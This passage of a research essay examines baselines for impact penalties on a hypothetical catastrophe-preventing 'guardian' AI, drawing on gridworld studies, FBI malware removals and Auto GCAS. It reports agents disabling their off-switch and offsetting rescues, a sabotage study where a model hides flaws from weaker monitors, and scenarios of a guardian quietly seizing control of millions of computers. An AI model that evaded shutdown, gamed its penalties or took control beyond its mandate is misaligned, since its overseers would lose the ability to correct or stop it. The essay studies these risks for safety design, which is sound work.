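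An AI would also have less claim to the allowance courts make for decisions made in haste. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a concurring opinion in *Barnes* joined by three other justices, emphasised that an officer must choose within seconds when a driver flees. The officer could let the driver go, give chase, shoot at the tyres or try to stop the car by hand, and each option endangers somebody. A computer might compare thousands of responses in those few seconds, so a standard based on a startled human would be too lenient for it.

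Kavanaugh lists letting the driver go as an option but doesn't treat it as safe, because the driver may hurt others and because regularly letting drivers go would encourage more of them to flee. A guardian that always stood by when its impact might be large would give attackers a similar incentive.

A guardian that predicts events far ahead would often be the only one to know that an ordinary act will end in disaster. Police officers are seldom in that position. Many of the people the guardian might restrain would be like a man described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, whose phone a terrorist has secretly connected to a bomb. His next call will kill somebody, but he has no reason to suspect this. McMahan holds that he isn't liable to defensive harm because he isn't morally responsible for the threat. Force against such people would need to meet the stricter test for bystanders. It would also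 often be unnecessary, since the guardian could warn them.

Proportionality would restrain a guardian much less than it restrains a person. It forbids killing someone to avoid a pinch, but almost any harm is small compared with human extinction. Most of the restraint would then have to come from the necessity requirement, which depends on honest estimates of whether gentler defences would succeed.

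Both tests may also miss a quiet takeover. If the guardian gains lasting control of 300 million computers and they keep working normally, few owners are worse off in any way they would notice. On the counterfactual account, this does little harm, although people have lost much of their ability to stop the guardian later. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers count the wrong done to a victim separately from the harm. Designers could similarly give loss of control its own weight, even when it leaves nobody worse off.

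Courts also work slowly and rely on being able to enforce their judgments. Nine years after Barnes died, the Supreme Court returned his mother's case to the lower courts without deciding whether the shooting was lawful. A police officer remains subject to the courts throughout such a delay, but a guardian might not if it had taken over the computers that courts, police and governments use.

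## Experiments with learning agents

Before a baseline is used in the real world, researchers can test it by training an agent with it and watching how the agent behaves. Most of these tests use *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Gridworlds are very simple, but they let researchers change the baseline while keeping everything else the same.

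### Two conveyor belts

The comparisons begin with the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. Its deviation measure, *relative reachability*, is based on how quickly the agent can get from one state of the world to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = *γ*ᴺ

where *N* is the number of steps the quickest route takes and *γ* is a number no greater than 1. With *γ* = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If *s* is the actual state and *s*′ is the baseline state, the deviation is

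*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over all states *x* of max(0, *R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*))

Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for states that are harder to reach than they would be from the baseline state. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage. A simpler penalty, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after any irreversible act. Under every baseline, agents with the simpler penalty pushed a box into a corner, where they could never retrieve it. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside.

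In the sushi world, a dish moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the vase world, a vase moves along a similar belt and breaks at the end unless the agent takes it off. The agent earns 50 points for doing so. The vase world is a small version of a guardian's task, because the harm happens unless the agent prevents it.

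Agents with relative reachability and *γ* = 0.99 behaved as follows.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Saves the vase and leaves it safe |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase and leaves it safe |

The starting-state baseline led to interference and the inaction baseline led to offsetting. The agent puts the vase back because of how the penalty is calculated. In the inaction baseline, the vase is already broken. After a rescue, the agent needs several moves to reach a state with a broken vase, so those states are slightly less reachable than in the baseline. The penalty for this is small but recurs at every remaining step, and the agent can avoid it by putting the vase back without losing the 50 points it has already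 earned.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried *γ* = 1, which counts only whether the agent can reach a state at all. The agent then left the vase safe under the inaction baseline too, because it could still have put the vase back on the belt and so hadn't lost access to any state. This works only if the rescue is reversible. A guardian that eliminated a worm and couldn't recreate it would lose access to every state in which the worm spreads, so it would still be penalized.

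The failures in these tests are stronger evidence than the successes. For each version of the penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agents never saw. None of the eight weights prevented the interference or the offsetting in the table. A guardian's designers couldn't find a good weight this way, because they would need to try each one on real catastrophes.

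The penalty itself caused the bad behaviour on the conveyor belts. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). The agent had only one way to save the vase, so the test can't show which baseline discourages excessive force.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure impact by what the agent could achieve. The designers choose a set of extra goals, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's score for an action is

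score = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the task, *λ* is the penalty weight and ∅ is the null action, so the formula uses the stepwise baseline. Suppose doing nothing would leave the agent able to earn 10 for one goal and 20 for another, and an action changes these amounts to 4 and 26. The changes add up to 12, which is 40% of the do-nothing total of 30, so the penalty is 0.4*λ*. A gain in ability adds as much to the penalty as an equal loss.

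The tests used five small worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to save a vase from a belt and leave it safe. Completing the task earned 1 point, and the researchers deducted 2 points for the side effect in a score the agent never saw. The agents below that had a penalty used 30 random goals and a weight of 0.67, and they planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

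| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Changing only the baseline produced the same two failures as on the belts. The agent with the inaction baseline put the vase back, and the agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet.

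The off-switch results are less consistent. Unless the agent disables it, the switch ends the test before the agent can reach its goal, so the best possible result is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled the switch at every weight up to 1. When Krakovna and colleagues used the same world, none of their starting-state agents disabled it. They suggest this was because disabling the switch is irreversible. Since two implementations of the same baseline gave opposite results in the same small world, a single gridworld result is weak evidence.

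According to both studies, an agent may disable its off switch if its penalty counts only losses. Staying on increases what the agent can achieve, and this penalty ignores increases. This is a serious drawback for a guardian, because ignoring increases keeps a rescue from counting as impact but also removes the penalty for escaping shutdown.

Turner and colleagues also found that no agent reached the goal when the weight *λ* was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the test, and the agent can then achieve none of its extra goals. Finishing therefore counts as losing 100% of its abilities and scores 1 − *λ*. By the same calculation, a guardian would incur a penalty of *λ* for switching itself off after a rescue.

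### Rewarding an agent for future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues replaces the penalty with a bonus. The agent receives a larger bonus if it could still carry out many possible future tasks, so damage reduces the bonus. Without a baseline, though, the agent also has a reason to stop anyone else from making those tasks impossible.

The paper defines the agent as having this incentive to interfere if some course of action would earn more than the default course when the reward for the current task is removed and only the bonus is left. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from state A to state B by default, but the agent can keep it in A. From A, the agent could later carry out either a task that requires A or one that requires B, but from B it could carry out only the latter. With *γ* = 0.99, the agent keeps the world in A unless the designers consider the task in B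 at least 100 times as likely as the task in A.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts each future task from the state the default course would have produced. If the real agent needs *n* steps for a task and the imagined agent needs *n*′, the bonus is *γ* to the power of whichever number is larger. If the imagined agent needs five steps, a real agent that needs three earns the same bonus as one that needs five. If the imagined agent could never do the task, the real agent earns no bonus for it. They prove that in a world without randomness, no course of action can then beat the default.

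In the sushi world, agents took the dish in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. The baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other four worlds, where nothing happened unless the agent caused it.

The default course in these tests runs from the beginning of the episode, as in the inaction baseline. The paper recommends this over the stepwise version, but none of its five worlds contains a rescue. Its vase stands in the agent's path and is otherwise in no danger. The paper therefore does not test its recommendation on the case in which agents had earlier put the vase back.

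As with relative reachability, a guardian whose baseline is a ruined world would have little reason to be careful after a rescue.

### A larger and less predictable world

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red patterns. It earns no points for green patterns, which break easily. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new living cells at random.

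The researchers score side effects against a world in which the agent did nothing. Small differences in that world grow quickly, so no single state can represent it. They therefore let it run without the agent and sample 1,000 successive states, then sample another 1,000 after the agent has finished. The score compares where living cells tend to be in the two samples. Even if the agent changes nothing, chance produces a deviation of about 10% of the number of random cells. The world without a catastrophe-preventing AI would also be a range of possible futures, and the effect of a modest intervention could be hard to distinguish from chance.

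This score counts every departure from the natural course of events as a side effect, so an agent that saved a green pattern from natural destruction would score worse than one that let it be destroyed. SafeLife is a good test of whether agents leave things alone, but in its present form it can't evaluate an AI meant to prevent catastrophes.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a starting-state penalty because it requires no simulation. In levels without spawners, a penalty weight of 1 gave a reasonable compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger weights, they tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, these agents would rather destroy a spawner than let it create new patterns. This is the same failure as in the sushi example, but in a much more complex environment.

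In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using the stepwise baseline and one automatically generated goal. They compared it with an agent that had no penalty and an agent penalized for the number of cells changed from the starting state.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, relative to no penalty | Result with the starting-state penalty |
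|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

With spawners, the attainable-utility agent also earned 11% more reward than the unpenalized agent, while the starting-state agent wandered erratically. In the three tasks without spawners, the starting state is nearly the same as the world would be without the agent, and the starting-state penalty prevented side effects at least reasonably well.

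This comparison is weaker evidence about baselines than the belt tests, because the two penalties also use different deviation measures. An agent penalized for the number of cells changed relative to the stepwise baseline might also have coped with spawners. The results also depended on the penalty's weight, which Turner and colleagues raised gradually to 0.1 during training. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

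Wainwright and Eckersley warn that the stepwise baseline may discourage agents from acting "precisely when safety demands that they act". Neither SafeLife study tests this warning, because an agent that does nothing in SafeLife never causes a side effect.

### A rescue that requires damage

In an old Chinese story, the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child from drowning in it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, the 2025 paper that rejected the starting-state baseline, turns the story into a gridworld. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats, some of which contain a trapped person.

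The researchers add two terms to this reward, both based on random goals and the stepwise baseline. One is a penalty for any reduction in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing. The other is a rescue reward based on any change in what the trapped person could achieve, assuming the same goals are worth pursuing from the person's position. The damage and the benefit therefore count separately, much as McMahan proposes for defensive force.

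In the simplest world with a trapped person, the vat stands on the shortest route to the goal. Agents with neither term smashed it and freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in the way. Agents with the penalty alone did so 0.3% of the time, and agents with both terms 99.8% of the time. In the three harder worlds, agents with the penalty alone rescued the person at most 0.2% of the time, and agents with both terms at least 99.5% of the time. The stepwise baseline didn't prevent the rescue, but the agent needed a separate reason to attempt it.

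In one world, the agent can rescue a person from a vat by smashing it. Smashing breaks every vat next to the agent, so doing it from the nearest position would also break an empty vat. From a position further away, the agent would break only the vat with the person inside. Agents with both terms took the longer route to that position.

The penalty probably didn't cause this apparently minimal response. In that world, 56.1% of the vats survived with only the rescue reward, and 51.9% with both the reward and the penalty. The penalty made a large difference only where nobody needed saving. In one such world, it raised the share of surviving vats from 0.7% to 99.2%. The researchers suggest that sparing the other vats may also have served the trapped person's interests. A guardian's designers couldn't rely on that, because damage to bystanders' computers may not harm the people it rescues.

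### Language-model agents and an adjustable weight

Overman and Bayati tested their self-adjusting penalty weight on language models, so their 2026 study is the most relevant to current AI agents. In their main test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three possible repairs for each of 300 real software faults, using low, medium and high effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the high-effort repair. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each repair after seeing only four random files from the project. The baseline was the low-effort repair, which never contained a planted flaw.

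| Accepted rate of flawed repairs | Actual rate | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always the baseline) | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but when it accepted flaws in 5% of cases, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more faults than always choosing the baseline.

Overman and Bayati also compared four ways of choosing the baseline, such as the low-effort repair or the repair with the highest average score. With a target of 10%, the rates of flawed repairs ranged from 9.8% to 11.1%. This doesn't mean that the baseline is unimportant. The rule for adjusting the weight guarantees that

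average loss ≤ *α* + (final weight − first weight) / (*η* × number of steps)

where *α* is the target and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. With *η* = 0.3 and 300 steps, a final weight 1 point above the first allows the average to exceed the target by only 1.1 percentage points. Any baseline will therefore give a rate at or near the target if the weight stays moderate. A poor baseline would show up in the share of faults solved, which this comparison leaves out.

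A second test used text adventure games in which the player faces moral choices. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. A choice counted as a loss only if it involved more violations than that action, so when every option was bad, choosing the least bad one was not a loss. In one game, always choosing the baseline earned 250 points. Unrestricted play earned 435 points, with violations at 30% of steps. With a 10% target, the agent earned 332 points, with violations at 8.2% of steps. Of the baselines in these experiments, this one is closest to a minimal response, but it requires the agent only to do the least harm, not to do enough to avert a danger.

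Overman and Bayati compared an adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. The agent had to reach a goal without harming them, and the baseline was to stay still. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjustable-weight agent did less harm in summer than the fixed-weight agent (61 versus 88). It did more harm in winter (55 versus 19) because it had become less cautious and explored more of the board. Overman and Bayati call this the correct trade-off, since less was at stake in winter.

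The same relaxation would be dangerous in a guardian that spends most of its time waiting. With *η* = 0.3 and a 5% target, 100 quiet steps lower the weight by up to 1.5, while a total failure raises it by only 0.285. The guardian could therefore enter a rare emergency with almost no penalty on its actions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring for those separately.

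### Adaptive threats and untested baselines

None of these studies includes an opponent that changes its behaviour in response to the agent. The belts move on a fixed schedule, and the person in the vat stays where they are. Overman and Bayati come closest, since their coding agent tries to get flaws past its reviewers. In one test, they raised the share of sabotaged cases from 20% to 80% and then lowered it again. With a 5% target, the rate of flawed repairs stayed between 3.8% and 6.7% in all three phases. But the researchers set those shares themselves. They calculated the main results for different targets by replaying the same saved repairs and scores, so the saboteur couldn't learn which flaws got through.

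No study here tests the competent-institution baseline or scores an agent against the least action needed to stop a threat. The rescue tests also don't let agents choose between defences with different chances of success, so they can't show whether penalising the rescue would make an agent prefer a defence that is more likely to fail.

A modified vase world could test several of these points. The agent could either lift the vase off the belt, which might fail, or tear out the belt, which would almost always work. A second learning agent could control the belt's speed and try to break the vase. SafeLife might suit the competent-institution baseline, because Wainwright and Eckersley designed it to be an interesting game for people as well as a test for AI. Researchers could record how skilled players protect a pattern from a spawner and penalize an agent for departing from what those players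 do.

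## The record of agencies and automatic systems that intervene

Court papers and news reports show how real institutions have responded to malicious software. If those responses are similar enough, designers could use them to set the competent-institution baseline.

### Deleting malware from other people's computers

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which many organizations use to run their own email. They left behind *web shells*, small scripts that would let them back in. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March. It and other companies released patches and detection tools. According to the Justice Department, owners removed the web shells from thousands of computers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of March.

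The FBI applied to a federal court in Texas for a warrant to delete the web shells. In a sworn statement attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent said the owners probably wouldn't delete them themselves, because the web shells had unique names and locations that made them hard to find, and some owners lacked the skill to remove them. The agent was arguing that deletion was necessary, since the FBI had already tried a gentler measure, a public warning campaign.

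The FBI planned to open each web shell with its password, copy it as evidence and send a command that made the server delete that one file. It had tested the command on its own server and found that no other files or services changed. It had also briefed an outside expert on the code. The warrant covered a list of specific file locations and did not authorize any other change to how the computers worked.

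The operation removed the web shells of only one early hacking group, and it did not patch the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware. The FBI asked for 14 days to carry it out. It also asked for permission to delay notifying the servers' owners by up to 30 days, because the hackers might have altered the web shells if they had heard about the plan. Afterwards it emailed the owners or asked their internet providers to pass on the notice.

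The FBI later took part in a larger operation against PlugX, malware that spreads through USB drives and lets hackers steal files from Windows computers. One version receives commands from a server whose address is written into the program, and French police had gained access to that server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* credits the French police and Sekoia, a cybersecurity company, with developing the removal method the FBI adopted.

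The hackers had built a "self-delete" command into PlugX. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the command makes PlugX delete the files it has created and the settings that start it with the computer. PlugX then writes a temporary script and stops running, and the script deletes the program, its folder and finally itself. Whenever an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI could ask for its internet address and send the command only if the computer was in the United States. Tests had shown that the command left legitimate files alone and sent no content back.

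The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had used nine warrants between August 2024 and 3 January to delete the PlugX malware from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Most of the owners had not known about the infection. The FBI notified owners afterwards through their internet providers.

The PlugX warrant is a more useful model for a guardian AI than the Exchange warrant, which listed its targets, because nobody can list the computers a worm will reach. The PlugX warrant described a method for identifying target computers, so it covered any US computer that contacted the server while carrying this version of the malware. Officials could write a guardian's standing orders in the same form.

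The FBI has used similar methods against other malware. In an operation against Emotet, about 2,000 US computers received a file from law enforcement in less than four weeks, but the Justice Department (2021) told a court that thousands of others known to have been infected had not received it. The FBI also sought permission to send commands that would permanently disable the Snake malware (Justice Department). In its application for a warrant against Qakbot, the Justice Department (2023) also asked for remote access to infected computers.

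All five applications rely on the same federal rule, which applies to computers that somebody has already damaged without authorization. A guardian defending against a worm would often have reason to patch healthy computers before the worm reached them, which the rule wouldn't cover.

### Less than a sufficient response

The Exchange and PlugX warrants both imply that the reference point is each computer as its owner had set it up, without the malware. The FBI was to keep each computer as close to that state as it could. This approach measures a guardian's impact by its intervention instead of the result, so preventing a theft would not have counted against the FBI.

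But the FBI did less than the smallest intervention that would suffice. In the Exchange operation it deleted web shells without patching the servers, so a hacker could still enter an unpatched server through the original flaw. If a guardian's designers defined safety as a low chance of another break-in, deleting the web shell alone would probably not count as sufficient, but deleting it and patching the server might. The minimal-response baseline would then permit the patch without a penalty, while a baseline based on what the FBI did would penalize it.

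Either baseline might be right. The FBI may have held back because it had concluded that owners should decide what software they run, or because a search warrant allowed no more. A record of what an agency did doesn't separate what the agency thought best from what the law allowed, so designers who copied the record would copy the legal limits along with the agency's judgment.

### Operators who took their own websites offline

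PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif worked out how to exploit them, with some help from AI. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

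On the evening before, PHP's maintainers warned the public of two critical flaws. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that several governments took websites offline before the patch was available. Nintendo also took services offline. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, released stopgap protections for some of its customers.

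The US National Security Agency took a middle position, telling organizations to patch, and to take a system offline if they couldn't update it immediately (NSA, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation took several systems offline until it could patch them safely, and for a time some users couldn't reach parts of Wikipedia (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*).

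By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted break-ins, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, quotes the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency as saying the agency had expected the attackers to move much faster. Meanwhile, Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline.

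Some attacks did succeed. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reported that two security companies had announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims, but that several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by 25 October. Two days later, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that attacks were working. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) then described 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. Whittaker concluded that the world had largely avoided mass hacking, partly through careful disclosure and partly through luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

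In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question. Some sites may have escaped because they were offline, and operators had to decide before anyone knew how hard the attack would be. Courts judge an officer's use of force without hindsight, and the same principle applies here.

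Competent operators could disagree about going offline because their forecasts and potential losses differ. Suppose an operator would lose 1 point from a day offline and 100 from a break-in. Going offline for the day is worthwhile if it would prevent a break-in that otherwise had more than a 1% chance of happening. An operator who puts the chance at 5% should close the site, and one who puts it at 0.5% should leave it running. If the loss from a break-in were only 10 points, even the first operator should stay online. A guardian that learned from the records of October 2026 would therefore need each operator's forecast, potential losses and actions. Otherwise it might treat a response to an unusually alarming forecast as the normal response to a software flaw.

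### Whether the cases define a baseline

| | Exchange | PlugX | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose systems | Other people's | Other people's | Mostly the operators' own |
| Intervention | Delete one group's web shells | Make the malware delete itself | Patch, filter traffic or go offline |
| Known scale | Hundreds of computers | About 4,258 computers and networks | Hundreds of websites offline |
| Approval | Court warrant | Nine court warrants | Usually the operator's own decision |
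| Duration | 14 days requested | About four months, under renewed warrants | Often until the operator had patched |

These cases vary too much to give designers a single outcome to use as the baseline. In October 2026, institutions that had received much the same warning chose anything from a stopgap filter to a complete shutdown. Measuring a penalty from the average of their responses would make little sense, because there is no meaningful midpoint between filtering a website's traffic and taking it offline.

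The cases are more alike in their limits. When the FBI altered other people's computers, it obtained a judge's approval, tested its command, worked within a time limit and arranged to notify the owners. It removed what the hackers had added and did not seek lasting control. In the PHP case, the institutions that shut down websites generally shut down their own. Designers could turn these limits into rules for a guardian. A narrow defence that only removed the worm could satisfy them, but a takeover of 300 million computers would break nearly all of them.

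However, most of this agreement comes from one agency. The five malware removals used the same legal rule, and later applications probably drew on earlier ones, so they count for less than five independent judgements. The cases are also selected, because the Justice Department publicizes operations that worked, and there is no comparable public record of those that officials rejected or that damaged somebody's computer. The public cases could therefore make the agency look more careful than it is.

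Scale is another problem. The narrow defence in the worm case alters 1 million computers and the agency in the scored example alters 5 million, which are about 235 times and more than 1,000 times as many as the PlugX operation reached. No real case here supports the 5 million figure, so a competent-institution baseline for a large worm would still be a guess.

The FBI also didn't face the time pressure that a worm would create. It expected to begin deleting web shells on about 9 April 2021, 38 days after Microsoft's announcement. The website operators acted within hours, but they didn't need anyone else's permission. None of these institutions acted on other people's computers as quickly as the operators acted, which a guardian would have to do.

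None of these threats came close to a catastrophe either, and an agency that respects owners' rights when the danger is stolen email may not do so when millions of lives are at risk. The restraint may also depend on whether those who intervene face consequences for it. A bank that closes its website loses its own customers' business, which gives it a reason to reopen, and FBI agents have to answer to judges. A guardian could copy this conduct without having these reasons for it, since it would lose no business by shutting down other people's websites, and after a takeover nobody might be able to hold it to account.

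### A system that waits for the pilot

Automatic systems can intervene in seconds. One of the best known is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a last-resort safety filter that has flown on F-16 fighter jets since 2014. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. At the last safe moment for a recovery, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

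Its engineers required the system to do no harm, not impede the pilot and avoid collisions, in that order of priority. This order may seem strange for a system meant to prevent crashes. In the worm case, a guardian that put low impact first, measured against the inaction baseline, did not intervene.

Auto GCAS avoids this because its engineers measured interference against what a competent pilot would do, not against the path the jet would take without the system. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose, and an automatic recovery during such a manoeuvre would be a nuisance. But a competent pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would pull up before the last moment, so a recovery at the last moment doesn't impede anybody. The system can therefore rank collision avoidance last among its priorities and still prevent collisions.

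The competent-institution baseline could work the same way for a guardian, which would let the responsible agency handle a threat and step in only once any competent agency would have acted. This supports the baseline more strongly than anything in the malware cases, because engineers have built a system on a similar principle and pilots have trusted their lives to it.

In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out of its dive. By the early 2020s, the system had saved at least ten pilots. Calculating its success rate would also require a count of the crashes it should have prevented but didn't.

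Waiting until the last moment would be much harder for a guardian than for a system that keeps jets from hitting the ground. The ground is fixed, and engineers can calculate how late a jet can still recover. A worm infects more computers every minute, and its author may hide it until a narrow defence can no longer succeed. A guardian that waited that long might have only the takeover left. Engineers also have a good idea of when a competent pilot pulls up, but the malware cases include no comparable figure for when a competent agency would stop a worm.

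An Auto GCAS recovery also lasts only a few seconds. It changes the path of one aircraft, and the pilot can override it. The system never has to decide whether to keep control for longer in case the pilot makes another mistake, but a guardian would face that decision after every attack.

### Prohibitions and a duty to act

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models lists a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. For example, Claude must never help anyone make biological weapons capable of mass casualties or attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

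Anthropic designed Claude's hard constraints as limits on its own actions, not goals for it to promote. Claude must not assist an attack with a biological weapon, but the constraints don't require it to prevent one, so it can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Anthropic adds that refusing can still conflict with Claude's other values and that excessive caution has serious drawbacks. But it wants the prohibitions to hold even where breaking one now would prevent a worse violation later.

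A rule that only forbids a guardian from attacking the power grid doesn't let it use someone else's threat to justify a takeover. It could make that familiar argument for excessive force if preventing attacks on the grid were an absolute goal.

Unlike duties, prohibitions of this kind also can't conflict with one another, because at least one action is always permitted. A guardian with a duty to protect two hospitals may have time to save only one. Anthropic's rule avoids such conflicts by permitting refusal.

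The first test of a baseline is meant to detect a guardian that fails by refusing to act. A guardian that did nothing while the worm cut off 40 million households would have complied with every prohibition on the list. Its designers would need to add a duty to act within the limits set by the prohibitions. They would still need a baseline to determine which of the permitted defences is proportionate.
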